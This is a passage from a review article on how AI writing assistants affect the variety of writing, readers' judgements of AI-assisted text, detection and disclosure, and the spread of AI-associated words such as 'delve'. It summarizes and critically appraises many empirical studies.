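The comparison with the first day is the weakest, because every student wrote without AI first and may have written differently the second time for other reasons. The differences between the three AI groups are more reliable. Stories were least alike when students did the planning, probably because most of the differences between stories, such as setting and conflict, come from the plan.

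Individual stories could also become richer as the collection became more uniform. The stories that ChatGPT planned and wrote combined 4.07 genres on average, compared with 3.45 for stories written without AI, but they tended to combine the same genres. They were also not better overall. Relative to the same students' unaided stories, their quality ratings were 0.43 points lower on a 7-point scale than those of students who worked with ChatGPT throughout. Hosanagar and Ahn used ChatGPT 3.5, and a current model might write better or more varied stories.

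### Paying people to be original

Participants in such experiments usually have little reason to stand out, but a college applicant writing an essay or a novelist looking for a publisher has a strong one. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* tested whether such an incentive matters. In one experiment, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 people wrote pitches for a digital camera. The researchers randomly gave half of the participants in each experiment a GPT-5 mini assistant to question freely. They also offered some participants a bonus for being among the most original and others a bonus for meeting a standard of technical quality.

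When people asked the model for a full text, its first drafts were very alike, and many of the stories began with the narrator waking up. The final texts varied more because people edited the drafts, asked for changes, or wrote something else. On average, the first drafts were 43% more similar to one another than the final texts were, as measured by embeddings. Experiments that compare raw model output with human writing will therefore overstate how alike texts become when writers edit that output.

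People did not remove all of the similarity, though. Assisted texts were still significantly more alike than unaided ones in 19 of 28 comparisons across the two experiments. In the story experiment, wording-based measures no longer showed a significant difference, but embedding measures still did. Writers seem to have changed the wording more than the story, much as the people who wrote about social media with a slanted assistant changed its wording but kept its ideas.

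The bonus for originality had a clear effect only in the camera experiment, where it made assisted pitches more diverse on six of seven embedding measures. In the story experiment, diversity also rose on most measures, but the differences could be due to chance. Even with the bonus, people with the assistant wrote less varied texts than people without the assistant. Those offered the bonus also scored somewhat lower on technical quality.

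People paid for originality still used the assistant but copied less from it. In the camera experiment, a median of 67% of their three-word phrases came from the model, compared with 87% for people paid for quality. In the story experiment, the people who copied least wrote stories about as varied as those written without AI.

People with more experience of AI tended to copy more, and heavier copying was associated with less varied texts. Experience may teach people to trust the output, or people who like accepting suggestions may use AI more. Following new users for a year could show which is true, but each participant took part in only one session, which lasted less than half an hour on average.

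### Evidence from 880,000 texts

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of homogenization, analysed more than 880,000 texts across three studies, including texts not written for experiments. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026.

The first study covered 318,490 stories from Reddit, 379,583 local news articles from the website Patch, and the abstracts of 80,238 computer science papers. The researchers scored the complexity of each text's writing and calculated the variance of the scores for each month from January 2018 to November 2024 (November 2023 for the news articles). They also used detection software to estimate the share of each month's texts that AI had written.

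After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the trend in variance turned downwards, or an existing decline sped up, in all three collections. The variance of research abstracts was already falling and then fell almost three times as fast. The variance of news had been rising slightly, and the downward turn in its trend was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

A change after November 2022 could have many causes, so Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of AI text in earlier months helped predict the variance, beyond what earlier variance already predicted. It did for abstracts, using the previous five months, and for Reddit, using the previous 20 months, but not for news. The Reddit result is fragile because a model that uses 20 previous months has to estimate about 40 quantities from 63 months of data.

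Sourati and colleagues also describe an immediate drop in variance when ChatGPT appeared, but their figures show this drop only for the news articles. That is the collection where AI use did not predict the variance, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. News editors may also hold articles to a house style, which would leave less variety for an assistant to remove.

For a more controlled test, the team had three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT, using neutral instructions. The rewrites mostly kept the original meaning, with 87% scoring above 0.95 for similarity to the originals. The table shows changes in the variance of complexity under two of the instructions, calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

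| Model and instruction | Research abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% (could be chance) |
| Gemini Pro, fix syntax and grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, fix syntax and grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3, fix syntax and grammar | +23% (could be chance) | −24% |

The paper's headline figure is a fall of 21–50%. In the model with four writers, this is equivalent to moving every text about 11–29% of the way towards a common point. Real texts don't all move by the same fraction, so these percentages are only a rough guide to the size of the effect. In the table, the effect also depends on the model and the instruction. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of research abstracts, the abstracts became more varied, if anything.

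These figures describe what would happen if everyone had a model rewrite every text in full, which few communities come close to doing. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals* (2026) looked for traces of researchers' native languages in their English abstracts. Those traces weakened more when a model rewrote the abstracts than they did between the periods before and after language models became common. The paper similarly concludes that full rewriting gives an upper limit on the current effect. The models Sourati and colleagues used are also at least two generations old.

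News coverage has sometimes been imprecise about what the study measured. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) describes a reduction in the complexity of language, but the study found that complexity varied less between texts, which can happen even if average complexity rises.

### Losing clues about the author

In their other two studies, Sourati and colleagues asked what readers and researchers lose when texts become more alike. People's word choices give weak clues to their age, politics and personality, and psychologists use these clues to study groups or look for signs of depression. The team trained software to guess authors' traits from texts by people who had answered questionnaires about themselves. They then had models rewrite the texts and ran the same software on the new versions.

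The software predicted all six kinds of trait less accurately from the rewritten texts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.62 for gender, from 0.66 to 0.59 for political affiliation, and from 0.35 to 0.26 for age group, where random guessing would score 0.24. The software also more often misclassified authors as male, as Democrats, or as older or less empathetic than they were.

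Part of the loss may come from the method. The software was trained on the original texts, so it may have missed clues that survived the rewriting in a different form. It might do better on rewritten texts if it were trained on them.

The last study looked at individual words. In the original texts, people who used more long words tended to score higher on openness to experience, but this link disappeared after rewriting. The link between openness and swearing remained. Clues that survived rewriting, like this one, would explain why the software still did better than chance.

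Losing these clues is not always bad. An applicant may be glad that an employer can't guess their age from a cover letter. But a doctor looking for early signs of depression in a patient's messages would want those clues.

### Forty-four years of conference papers

Other researchers have looked for homogenization in real writing and found little. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. They compared the 2024 to 2026 editions, the first whose authors could have used widely available AI tools, with the previous three.

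The writing shifted to longer words and slightly shorter sentences. Its reading ease, a score based on word and sentence length, fell from 30.8 in 2021 to 18.6 in 2026. Lower scores mean harder texts, and anything below 30 counts as very difficult. The main measure of vocabulary variety rose by 18.9%. Kosch and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the claim that language models reduce linguistic diversity.

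This conclusion goes too far, because the vocabulary measure describes variety within a single paper. Authors could all use a wider range of words and still use the same words as each other. Similarly, falling reading ease shows that the typical paper changed, but not whether papers became more or less alike.

One of Kosch and colleagues' measures compares papers with each other. They drew 25 papers from each year, took the first 2,000 words of each, and calculated the share of four-word phrases that appeared in at least two papers. This share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% in 2021–2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. The small rise began with papers submitted in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and ended in the year when AI use was probably at its highest.

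This is good evidence that CHI papers did not come to share many more stock phrases. They may still have become more alike in complexity, which Sourati and colleagues measured in abstracts, or in their arguments. Applying both teams' measures to the same papers would show whether the studies really disagree.

### Writers who moved in different directions

Averages can also hide differences between writers. *Writing in Symbiosis* (Doshi and Li, 2025; not the Doshi of the story experiment) followed 2,100 people who had posted on public servers of the chat platform Discord both before and after ChatGPT's release. It measured how "AI-like" each person's writing was using two language models, one trained only on text written before 2022 and the other Llama 3, released in 2024. Text counted as more AI-like if Llama 3 could predict it much more easily than the older model could.

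Software then sorted people by how their writing had changed. About 18% had moved towards the AI-like style, and Doshi and Li call them Adopters. The 21% they call Resistors had kept their earlier style or moved away from the AI-like one. The largest group, the 41% they call Pragmatists, wrote more about AI but changed their style only moderately. The remaining fifth fitted no group.

Across all the Discord writing, the AI-like measure rose by 23% by mid-2023, then fell by 18% from its peak into 2024. In research papers, which Doshi and Li analysed separately, it rose by 15% and fell by 12%. If the falls are percentages of the peak, both averages ended only about 1% above where they started. If they are percentages of the starting level, about a fifth of each rise remained. Either way, much of the early drift reversed. Doshi and Li did not report whether it reversed in all three groups.

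The names of the groups suggest intentions that nobody measured. Doshi and Li did not know who used AI, and a writer labeled a Resistor may never have thought about AI. Llama 3 was also trained on more recent text, so new slang and topics could be easier for it to predict even if a person wrote every word. The researchers reduced this problem by balancing topics between the two periods but could not remove it.

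Still, these results suggest that some people's style changed and others' did not. As the example with four writers shows, a collection can then stay varied, or even become more varied, while the writers who use AI become more alike.

### Students stop delving

Words that language models overuse, such as "delve" and "intricate", are a simple way to trace AI use in real writing. In *Style, Sentiment, and Quality of Undergraduate Writing in the AI Era* (2025), Matthew Mak and colleagues analysed 4,820 research reports written by 2,000 psychology students at the University of Warwick between 2016 and 2025. Use of such words rose sharply until 2024, then fell in 2025.

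After ChatGPT's release, the reports also became more formal and more positive in tone, whatever the topic and whether or not the student's results were statistically significant. When the researchers had GPT models rewrite reports from before ChatGPT, the rewrites resembled the later reports more closely than the originals did. Grades and feedback did not change, and no student declared using AI.

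Mak said in the University of Warwick's *Positive & Polished* that the positive tone raises concerns about AI making students' voices more alike. The published results don't show whether this is happening, because they describe the average report and not the differences between reports. In a later talk, *Psychology Undergraduate Writing in the AI era*, Mak (2026) described extending the data to 2026 and adding a measure of how similar the reports' content was, but the published summary gives no result for that measure.

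Students may still be using AI even though marker words have become less common. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing*, a study of more than 1,600 data analysis reports from 2021 to 2025, found that students' style and choice of verbs had become more like a language model's, especially in openings and endings. In those parts, students have to summarize their work and make it sound important, which a chatbot does easily. Students may also find it easier to remove "delve" than to change the rhythm of a whole conclusion.

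### AI text, imitation and avoidance

Several kinds of behaviour could explain a change in a collection of texts. Writers may copy AI-generated sentences into their work. They may pick up AI phrasing by reading it and use it in their own sentences, as may have happened with some AI-associated words in speech. Or they may avoid wording that readers associate with AI, including words they used to like.

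The long-term effects depend on why texts have become more alike. If AI-generated text is the only cause, variety should return when people write without an assistant. If people have picked up the assistant's style, they would keep it after they stopped using it. If people avoid words that sound like AI, counts of those words would fall even as AI use grew.

Some evidence suggests that texts become more alike because writers use AI text directly, rather than because they imitate it. In *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*, Cong and Zhu (2024) analysed more than 627,000 papers from 2021 to 2023. After ChatGPT's release, researchers who appeared to use GPT for revision moved towards its style, and junior researchers came to write more like senior ones. Researchers who did not appear to use GPT had a more stable style, but their writing should also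 have changed if everyone had been imitating AI.

But Cong and Zhu identified users by whether their abstracts looked like GPT revisions, so people who had only imitated GPT's style were also more likely to be counted as users. The data also end about a year after ChatGPT's release, which may be too soon for imitation to show.

Data on declared AI use avoid this circularity. *Lexical Diffusion* compared the discussion sections of ophthalmology articles with and without disclosed AI help. Those with disclosed help contained about 6.4 more AI-associated words per 1,000, while ordinary academic words were equally common in both groups. But people who disclose AI use may be unusual, and some of the other authors probably used AI without mentioning it. Disclosure would not have identified any AI users among the Warwick students.

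The rise and fall of "delve" is harder to explain. In CHI papers, it appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. Mak and colleagues suggest that students were hiding traces of AI. Kosch and colleagues think it more likely that newer models stopped producing the word, because authors did not cut back on all AI-associated words. "Underscore", for example, rose from 0.12 in 2022 to 0.83 in 2024 and 1.23 in 2026. That argument is not decisive, since authors hiding their use of AI would avoid only the words they knew to be suspicious, and "delve" was the best known.

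How far a word's frequency falls also helps explain why it fell. If models stopped using "delve", its frequency should return to roughly its level before ChatGPT, and it should fall further if people who had always liked the word also began to avoid it. At CHI it returned almost exactly to that level, which fits a change in models or authors deleting the word from AI drafts. There is little sign that people who already used the word gave it up.

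The table sets out what each explanation predicts for three kinds of text.

| Explanation | AI users writing with AI | AI users writing alone | People who never use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct AI text | Closer to AI style | Same as before | Same as before |
| Imitation | Closer to AI style | Closer to AI style | Closer to AI style, if they read much AI text |
| Avoidance | Fewer of the famous AI words, but other AI habits may remain | Fewer of the famous words than before ChatGPT | Fewer of the famous words, if they fear suspicion |

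Most existing data cover only the first column, and researchers usually have to guess who used AI. They would not have to guess if software recorded how each sentence entered a document. Universities already have material for the second column, because many students write coursework at home and exam answers by hand. If recent students' exam answers are as varied as those from 2019, but their coursework is less varied than it was then, the students have probably not absorbed the AI's style. Evidence so far is thin. Students who had used ChatGPT for five days still listed more similar ideas a month later, but on only one task.

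Researchers could also separate avoidance from changes in the models by giving the same requests to versions released in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026. If the older versions write "delve" and the newer ones don't, changes in the models explain at least part of the decline. If the newer versions still write it, people must be taking it out.

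## Readers' judgements: quality, trust and disclosure

Readers may neither notice the word "delve" in an AI draft nor think less of the text because of it, though writers who delete the word presumably expect both. There are three separate questions about readers' judgements: how they judge AI-assisted text when they don't know its origin, whether they can recognize it, and how they react to disclosure (being told that AI helped). The same person can prefer an assisted text, fail to recognize it, and rate it lower after learning that AI helped.

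### Judging text without knowing its origin

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared passages written entirely by AI with passages by expert writers. The experts, who had trained in leading US creative-writing programmes, wrote up to 450 words in the style of a famous author, such as Margaret Atwood or Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the same instructions. The researchers also tested versions of ChatGPT that they had trained further, each on the complete works of one of 30 authors.

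Twenty-eight expert writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared unlabelled human and AI passages side by side, choosing which better matched the author's style and which was better written. The experts never judged their own passages. The table shows how often each group picked the AI passage. The figures for AI given only instructions were calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

| Readers | Judging | AI with instructions only | AI trained further on the author's books |
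|---|---|---|---|
| Expert writers | Style | 29% | 74% |
| Expert writers | Quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Quality | 57% | 70% |

The paper's odds ratios sound more dramatic than its percentages. The ratio for the experts' judgements of style after further training is 8.16, which is the same result as picking the AI passage 74% of the time. It is so large because it divides the odds of picking the AI passage (74 to 26) by the odds of picking the human one (26 to 74).

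Training the AI further changed the experts' judgements most. Before that, they tended to reject the passages that detection software rated most AI-like, partly because of clichés. Afterwards the software flagged 3% of the AI passages, down from 97%. General readers hardly agreed about quality, so their 57% is a slight average preference among people with very different tastes. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found a similar divide among 101 people who judged 1,471 stories. One group, mostly non-experts, valued readability and rich wording, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about how a story developed its themes.

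Imitating a famous author for 450 words is a narrow test. The experts might have written better in their own voices, and readers can't judge from a short passage whether a plot holds together. Most people also use assistants that haven't been specially trained on one writer's books.

Studies of human text that AI has improved find smaller differences. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* used six real posts written before 2020. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 3, a small open model, each refined them under four prompts. The 214 participants each rated one original and three refined posts, without labels, on scales from 1 to 5. Refined posts scored 0.016 points higher on trustworthiness and 0.013 higher on transparency. Given the margins of error, the true average effect of refining these posts is probably no more than about 0.14 points in either direction.

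The prompt mattered more. Posts scored 0.23 points higher on trustworthiness when the prompt asked the model to fit the post to LinkedIn and add one new idea than when it just said "Refine this post." The model made up the new idea, and the original author had not checked it. Readers could not know this, so they gave the author credit for the idea.

Doshi and Hauser's readers, who were not told which writers had access to AI ideas, also preferred the stories by writers who did. In these two experiments, AI help did not lower writers' ratings from readers who did not know about it.

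Book sales show what readers choose when they spend their own money. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text. Books with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-generated made up 20% of titles but only 12.1% of early sales.

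Novels with a smaller amount of flagged text are closer to what most people mean by assisted writing. They made up 17.1% of titles and 16.2% of sales, so light use was associated with almost no loss of sales. But the software has many chances to flag human writing by mistake in a whole novel, so some of these books may contain no AI text.

An earlier study by Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI books had fewer readers and lower star ratings, according to Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026). Heavily generated books may have done poorly as much because of haste as because of the software, since some of their authors published dozens of books a year.

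### Recognizing AI text

People are poor at recognizing fully AI-generated text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-generated academic texts and 64% of human ones. In another, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not distinguish AI-written advice from expert advice.

In the LinkedIn experiment, readers showed some ability to spot posts that a person wrote and AI refined. Excluding "don't know" answers, they suspected AI in 50% of the refined posts and 25% of the originals. Readers were right 49% of the time, and the paper concludes that they could barely tell the difference, but a coin toss is the wrong comparison because three in every four posts were refined.

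Asking the model not to sound like AI did not make its edits harder to detect. Readers identified 45% of the posts refined with that prompt as AI-altered, compared with 39% of those refined with a plain request.

Readers often can't explain why they suspect that a text was written with AI. Anson and Cole (2026), in *Empirical Studies of Writing and Generative AI*, describe a study by Velasquez and colleagues in which 76 readers judged three research abstracts: one by a student, one by ChatGPT, and one by a student that ChatGPT had revised. The readers mentioned generic language and overused transitions, but many sensed that something was wrong before they could identify a specific feature. One wrote that it was hard to say what had made them suspicious.

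These hunches can mislead. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, showed 251 judges pairs of opinion pieces and asked which one a human had written. Both writers in every pair had used the same chatbot, and most had copied its replies almost word for word. Judges slightly favoured writers who had been warned that detection software would check their work, by 54% to 46%. But only 21 people wrote the pieces, and the statistical test treated all 1,999 judgements as independent, so a few unusually natural pieces could have produced the result.

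Software does better, but it also has more trouble with AI-edited text. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), three classifiers separated human from AI-generated text with 93–99% accuracy, and human from AI-edited text with 70–93% accuracy. Some detectors also mistake professional editing for AI writing. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran several detectors on 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. The same edits raised the AI scores from some detectors and lowered those from others.

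### How much AI text readers meet

How often a suspicion is correct depends partly on how common AI text is. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. They corrected for human text wrongly flagged as AI by measuring how often their detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text.

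Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* used the same archive but only English-language pages. In July 2026, about 10% of its sample showed signs of AI authorship, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, 35% did.

The best count for newspapers comes from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), which checked 186,507 articles from 1,528 US newspapers. It used detection software from Pangram, a company whose staff were among the researchers.

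| Texts | Date | Share with AI text | Detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages in all languages (Visokay and colleagues) | August 2026 | 24%, after correction | Main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones, and caught only 36% of AI text in other languages |
| English web pages (Pew Research Center) | July 2026 | About 10% | Wrongly flagged about 1% |
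| Self-published novels on Amazon (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues) | January 2023 to March 2026 | 20% with substantial AI text, 17% with some | Wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of AI ones |
| US newspaper articles (Russell and colleagues) | June to September 2025 | 9% | Wrongly flagged 0.001% of news texts by the company's figures, and 0.08% of human texts in an outside test |

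The two web estimates differ by more than the table shows. For English-only pages, Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33%, more than three times Pew's figure, although both teams used the same open detector. Pew set a stricter threshold for calling a page AI-written and reported the share that the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues added an estimate of the AI text it missed and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters. It is unclear whether these choices explain the whole gap, so the true share for English pages could be anywhere from about a tenth to a third.

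People who read mainly well-known sites and national newspapers probably see much less AI text than these averages imply. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the sites that other sites link to least, but on only 11.6% of pages from the most central sites, such as Wikimedia. At newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, 1.7% of articles contained AI text, compared with 9.3% at smaller papers.

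Opinion pages are an exception. In the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, the software Russell and colleagues used flagged 4.5% of opinion articles for AI use, but only 0.7% of news articles. Many of the flagged articles were by prominent guests, including senators and chief executives.

There is no good recent figure for how many online reviews are written by AI. Spero (2025), in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, gives Pangram's own count, which is now well over a year old. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for indirect signs of AI use in 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. In the week after OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices, reviews without proof of purchase became slightly more negative than verified ones. The researchers suspect that some firms were using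 AI to attack competitors, but say they can't estimate how many reviews AI wrote.

These shares help show how often readers' suspicions would be wrong. Suppose readers suspect half of AI-assisted texts and a quarter of the others, as in the LinkedIn experiment. If 100 texts in 1,000 had AI help, readers would correctly suspect 50 and wrongly suspect 225, so more than four in five suspicions would be wrong. If half of the texts had AI help, a third would be wrong. Participants in the experiment were asked to look for AI, so ordinary readers probably suspect it less often.

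### What happens when readers are told

Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged newspaper articles by hand and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Writers have a reason not to disclose it. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people in total and found that participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI for their work, even when the work was the same. Disclosure lowered investors' trust in an advertiser by 18% and clients' trust in a graphic designer by 20%, according to Datbot's *AI transparency with customers*, a company's summary of the research.

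Disclosing AI use reduced trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The reduction was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear. Trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use. Writers who disclose therefore lose less trust than those who are exposed, but more than those who stay silent and are never found out.

These experiments don't show whether readers object to the text or to the idea of AI. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, tested the two explanations separately, using product reviews that were either human-written or wholly AI-generated. They told some readers the truth about a review's origin and others the opposite. Readers rated reviews as less useful and persuasive when they believed AI had written them. Among reviews they believed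 a person had written, they rated the AI ones no lower than the human ones.

In a second experiment, telling readers that a person had written the review and AI had edited it also lowered ratings, but by less than telling them that AI had written the whole review. Both drops largely disappeared when the researchers added that the review was based on a verified experience. Readers apparently worried more about whether the reviewer had used the product than about the prose.

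Suspicion may have similar effects outside experiments. Knight and colleagues also collected Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants from January 2022 to August 2023. Reviews that software flagged as AI-written got about 0.17 standard deviations fewer "useful" votes, although nobody had labelled them. Because weaker reviewers may have been more likely to use AI, the researchers compared the same reviewers before and after ChatGPT's release. The effect shrank but remained, except among reviewers whom Yelp had vetted. The flagged reviews may also have been worse in ways that the experiments didn't capture, since reviewers in 2023 had weaker AI models and perhaps less practice.

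How much AI contributed also matters to readers. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), researchers told people that AI had produced 0%, 10%, 30% or 70% of a text. Some who were told 10% said it did not change their evaluation because the human author still seemed to be in control. One who was told 0% gave a high rating because they considered the author intelligent and sincere. If readers generally reward human work, writers who use no AI could benefit from saying so.

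Experts may feel this more strongly than most. After the imitation experiment in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), the researchers told the expert writers that they had often preferred the AI passages. Many responded that the value of writing lies more in the process and intention behind it than in the quality of the result. That could be a rationalization, but it gave them a consistent reason to like a text less once they knew its origin, because they were judging the origin too.

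Labels don't always affect readers' judgements. A 2022 paper described in Darden School of Business' *AI disclosure dilemma* found that people believed news less when they thought AI had written it. But in a large 2024 experiment by Li and Yang, labelling content as AI-generated did not significantly change how accurate readers thought it was, whether it was AI-generated misinformation or written by humans. A news reader may have other ways to judge a claim, such as what they already know, while a client deciding whether to trust a designer may have little else to go on.

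### Suspecting the person behind a message

Readers of an email or a personal profile judge the sender as well as the text. Before ChatGPT, researchers were already studying AI-mediated communication, in which software modifies, augments or generates messages on someone's behalf. In a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, described in the LinkedIn paper, people read Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans. They trusted hosts less when a label said that the host had used an AI writing assistant.

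The drop in trust appeared only when people thought they were reading a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles, not when they thought all the profiles were AI-written. Jakesch and colleagues called this the Replicant Effect. It suggests that distrust comes from trying to work out who has used AI, so readers can also distrust people who wrote every word themselves. In six later experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, with more than 4,600 people, readers could not reliably identify AI-generated self-descriptions for jobs, home rentals or dating.

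AI help can also change how a recipient sees a sender when the recipient doesn't suspect it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, readers rated the writers of paragraphs about politics on 29 qualities, including personality, emotions and demographic background. AI help made the writers seem more extreme and more confident, although nobody had mentioned AI to the readers. A colleague who gets an AI-polished email might therefore think the sender is more confident in a plan than the sender really is, and act on that impression.

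It is hard to say how well these results apply to people who know each other, because Airbnb guests and people on dating sites are judging strangers. Someone who has read a colleague's emails for ten years knows how that colleague normally writes and may notice a change that a stranger would miss. They also have other evidence of whether the colleague is trustworthy, so any one suspicious message should have less effect.

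Regular correspondence also raises the chance of being caught hiding AI use. Suppose that a sender loses twice as much trust through exposure as through disclosure. Hiding AI use then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure stays below one half. If each email carries a 2% chance of exposure, the total chance passes one half after about 35 emails, which some office workers send in less than a week. These numbers are invented, but they show how hiding AI use could make sense for a single cover letter and be a mistake with a manager.

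### One text or a steady diet

Most of these experiments had people read a handful of texts in one sitting, so they can measure readers' first reactions well but not the effects of reading assisted text every day for years.

One reason is that readers can tire of a style. Suppose they rate a polished post half a point higher than a plain one at first, but their rating of polished posts drops by 0.05 points with each similar post they read. The advantage disappears after ten posts, and after 20 they rate the polished post half a point lower than the plain one. An experiment that shows each person one post would measure only the initial gain.

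Readers' expectations can change as well. The Replicant Effect depends on believing that some texts are AI-written and others aren't, and people form that belief from everything else they read. If they come to assume that nearly everyone uses AI, suspecting a sender of using it might no longer reduce their trust much. They might also stop taking a warm email or a thoughtful review as a sign of effort, even when a person has written it without help. An experiment that sets readers' expectations with a sentence of instructions can't show which of these beliefs they would develop on their own.

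People in experiments also have to read what they are given. Elsewhere, readers can skim, unsubscribe or stop trusting a website. The dissatisfied ones may then stop giving ratings, so the average rating could stay stable while the audience shrinks.

None of the experiments described here measured the same readers again weeks or months later. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* does examine how people's views change, but only in reaction to a single disclosure. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the trust penalty will fade as AI becomes more widespread.

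Book sales give indirect evidence of how readers' responses have changed over several years. Conversable Economist reports that the gap in readership between human and AI books narrowed substantially between 2023 and 2025. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues found that novels with substantial AI text went from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20% of sales in their sample by the second quarter of 2026. Readers may be getting used to the style, or newer models may be producing better books. Many more AI books are also on sale, which could raise their share of sales even if readers liked each one no better. Sales totals can't separate these explanations because they don't show whether someone who bought one of these novels in 2023 later bought another.

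## Language change: readers who take up AI phrasing

Readers who meet a lot of AI-assisted text may start to use its wording themselves. If so, AI writing assistants affect the language of people who never use one. The concern is a loop with four steps:

1. AI-assisted text reaches readers.
2. Readers adopt some of its wording.
3. The wording appears in what they write and say without help.
4. Developers train later models on text that contains it, and those models produce more of it.

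There is strong evidence that AI text reaches readers. Visokay and colleagues found it on about a quarter of web pages, and Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated that roughly 35% of newly published websites had it by mid-2025. Pew Research Center tracked 27 words and phrases typical of AI, such as "pivotal" and "tapestry", on English pages published after ChatGPT's release. Their combined frequency rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026.

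### Picking up words from a chatbot

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since extended with data up to April 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues tested whether people keep words they meet in a short chat. In a game, 496 people had to pick out a picture from a chatbot's written description. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each person.

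After 12 rounds and three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23%. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

This is good evidence that people can adopt a word without realizing it. But three minutes is a short delay, and switching from "cup" to "mug" is easier than starting to say "delve".

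People also pick up words from each other. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that users matched the chatbot's style about as much as people match another person's. A chatbot may therefore influence any one user's vocabulary no more than another person would, but its reach is unusual because hundreds of millions of people talk to the same model.

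There is less evidence that people adopt wording from text they only read. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, 47 people wrote with and without seeing an AI suggestion. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between their words and the AI's was 0.108 with the suggestion and 0.093 without it. They saw the suggestion during the writing task itself, so the result can't show whether anyone kept using the words afterward.

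### News writing in 34 languages

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for AI wording in news. For each language, Juzek gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared its completions with the original endings. In English, the model used "emphasize" 5,180 times and the journalists used it 16 times. Verbs meaning "emphasize" were among the model's 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

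Juzek then tracked the 20 most overused words in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, they became 15.1% more common on average, while 20 comparison words that the model and the journalists had used about equally often became 4.5% less common. The overused words became more common in 26 languages, including English (by 25.5%), and less common in eight, including Persian and Japanese.

These figures can't show whether journalists were imitating AI or using it to write. If AI wrote 5% of English news sentences and used these words six times as often as journalists do, the words would become 25% more common without any journalist adopting them. The news collection consists of shuffled sentences with no record of where each came from, so Juzek could not separate AI-written sentences from the rest.

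The mix of news sites may also have changed between the two periods, which could explain some of the declines. In the ten languages with data back to 2012, many of the words were already slowly becoming more common before 2022, then rose faster. Juzek suggests that people come to accept words they see often, but did not test this and makes no strong causal claim.

### Unscripted speech

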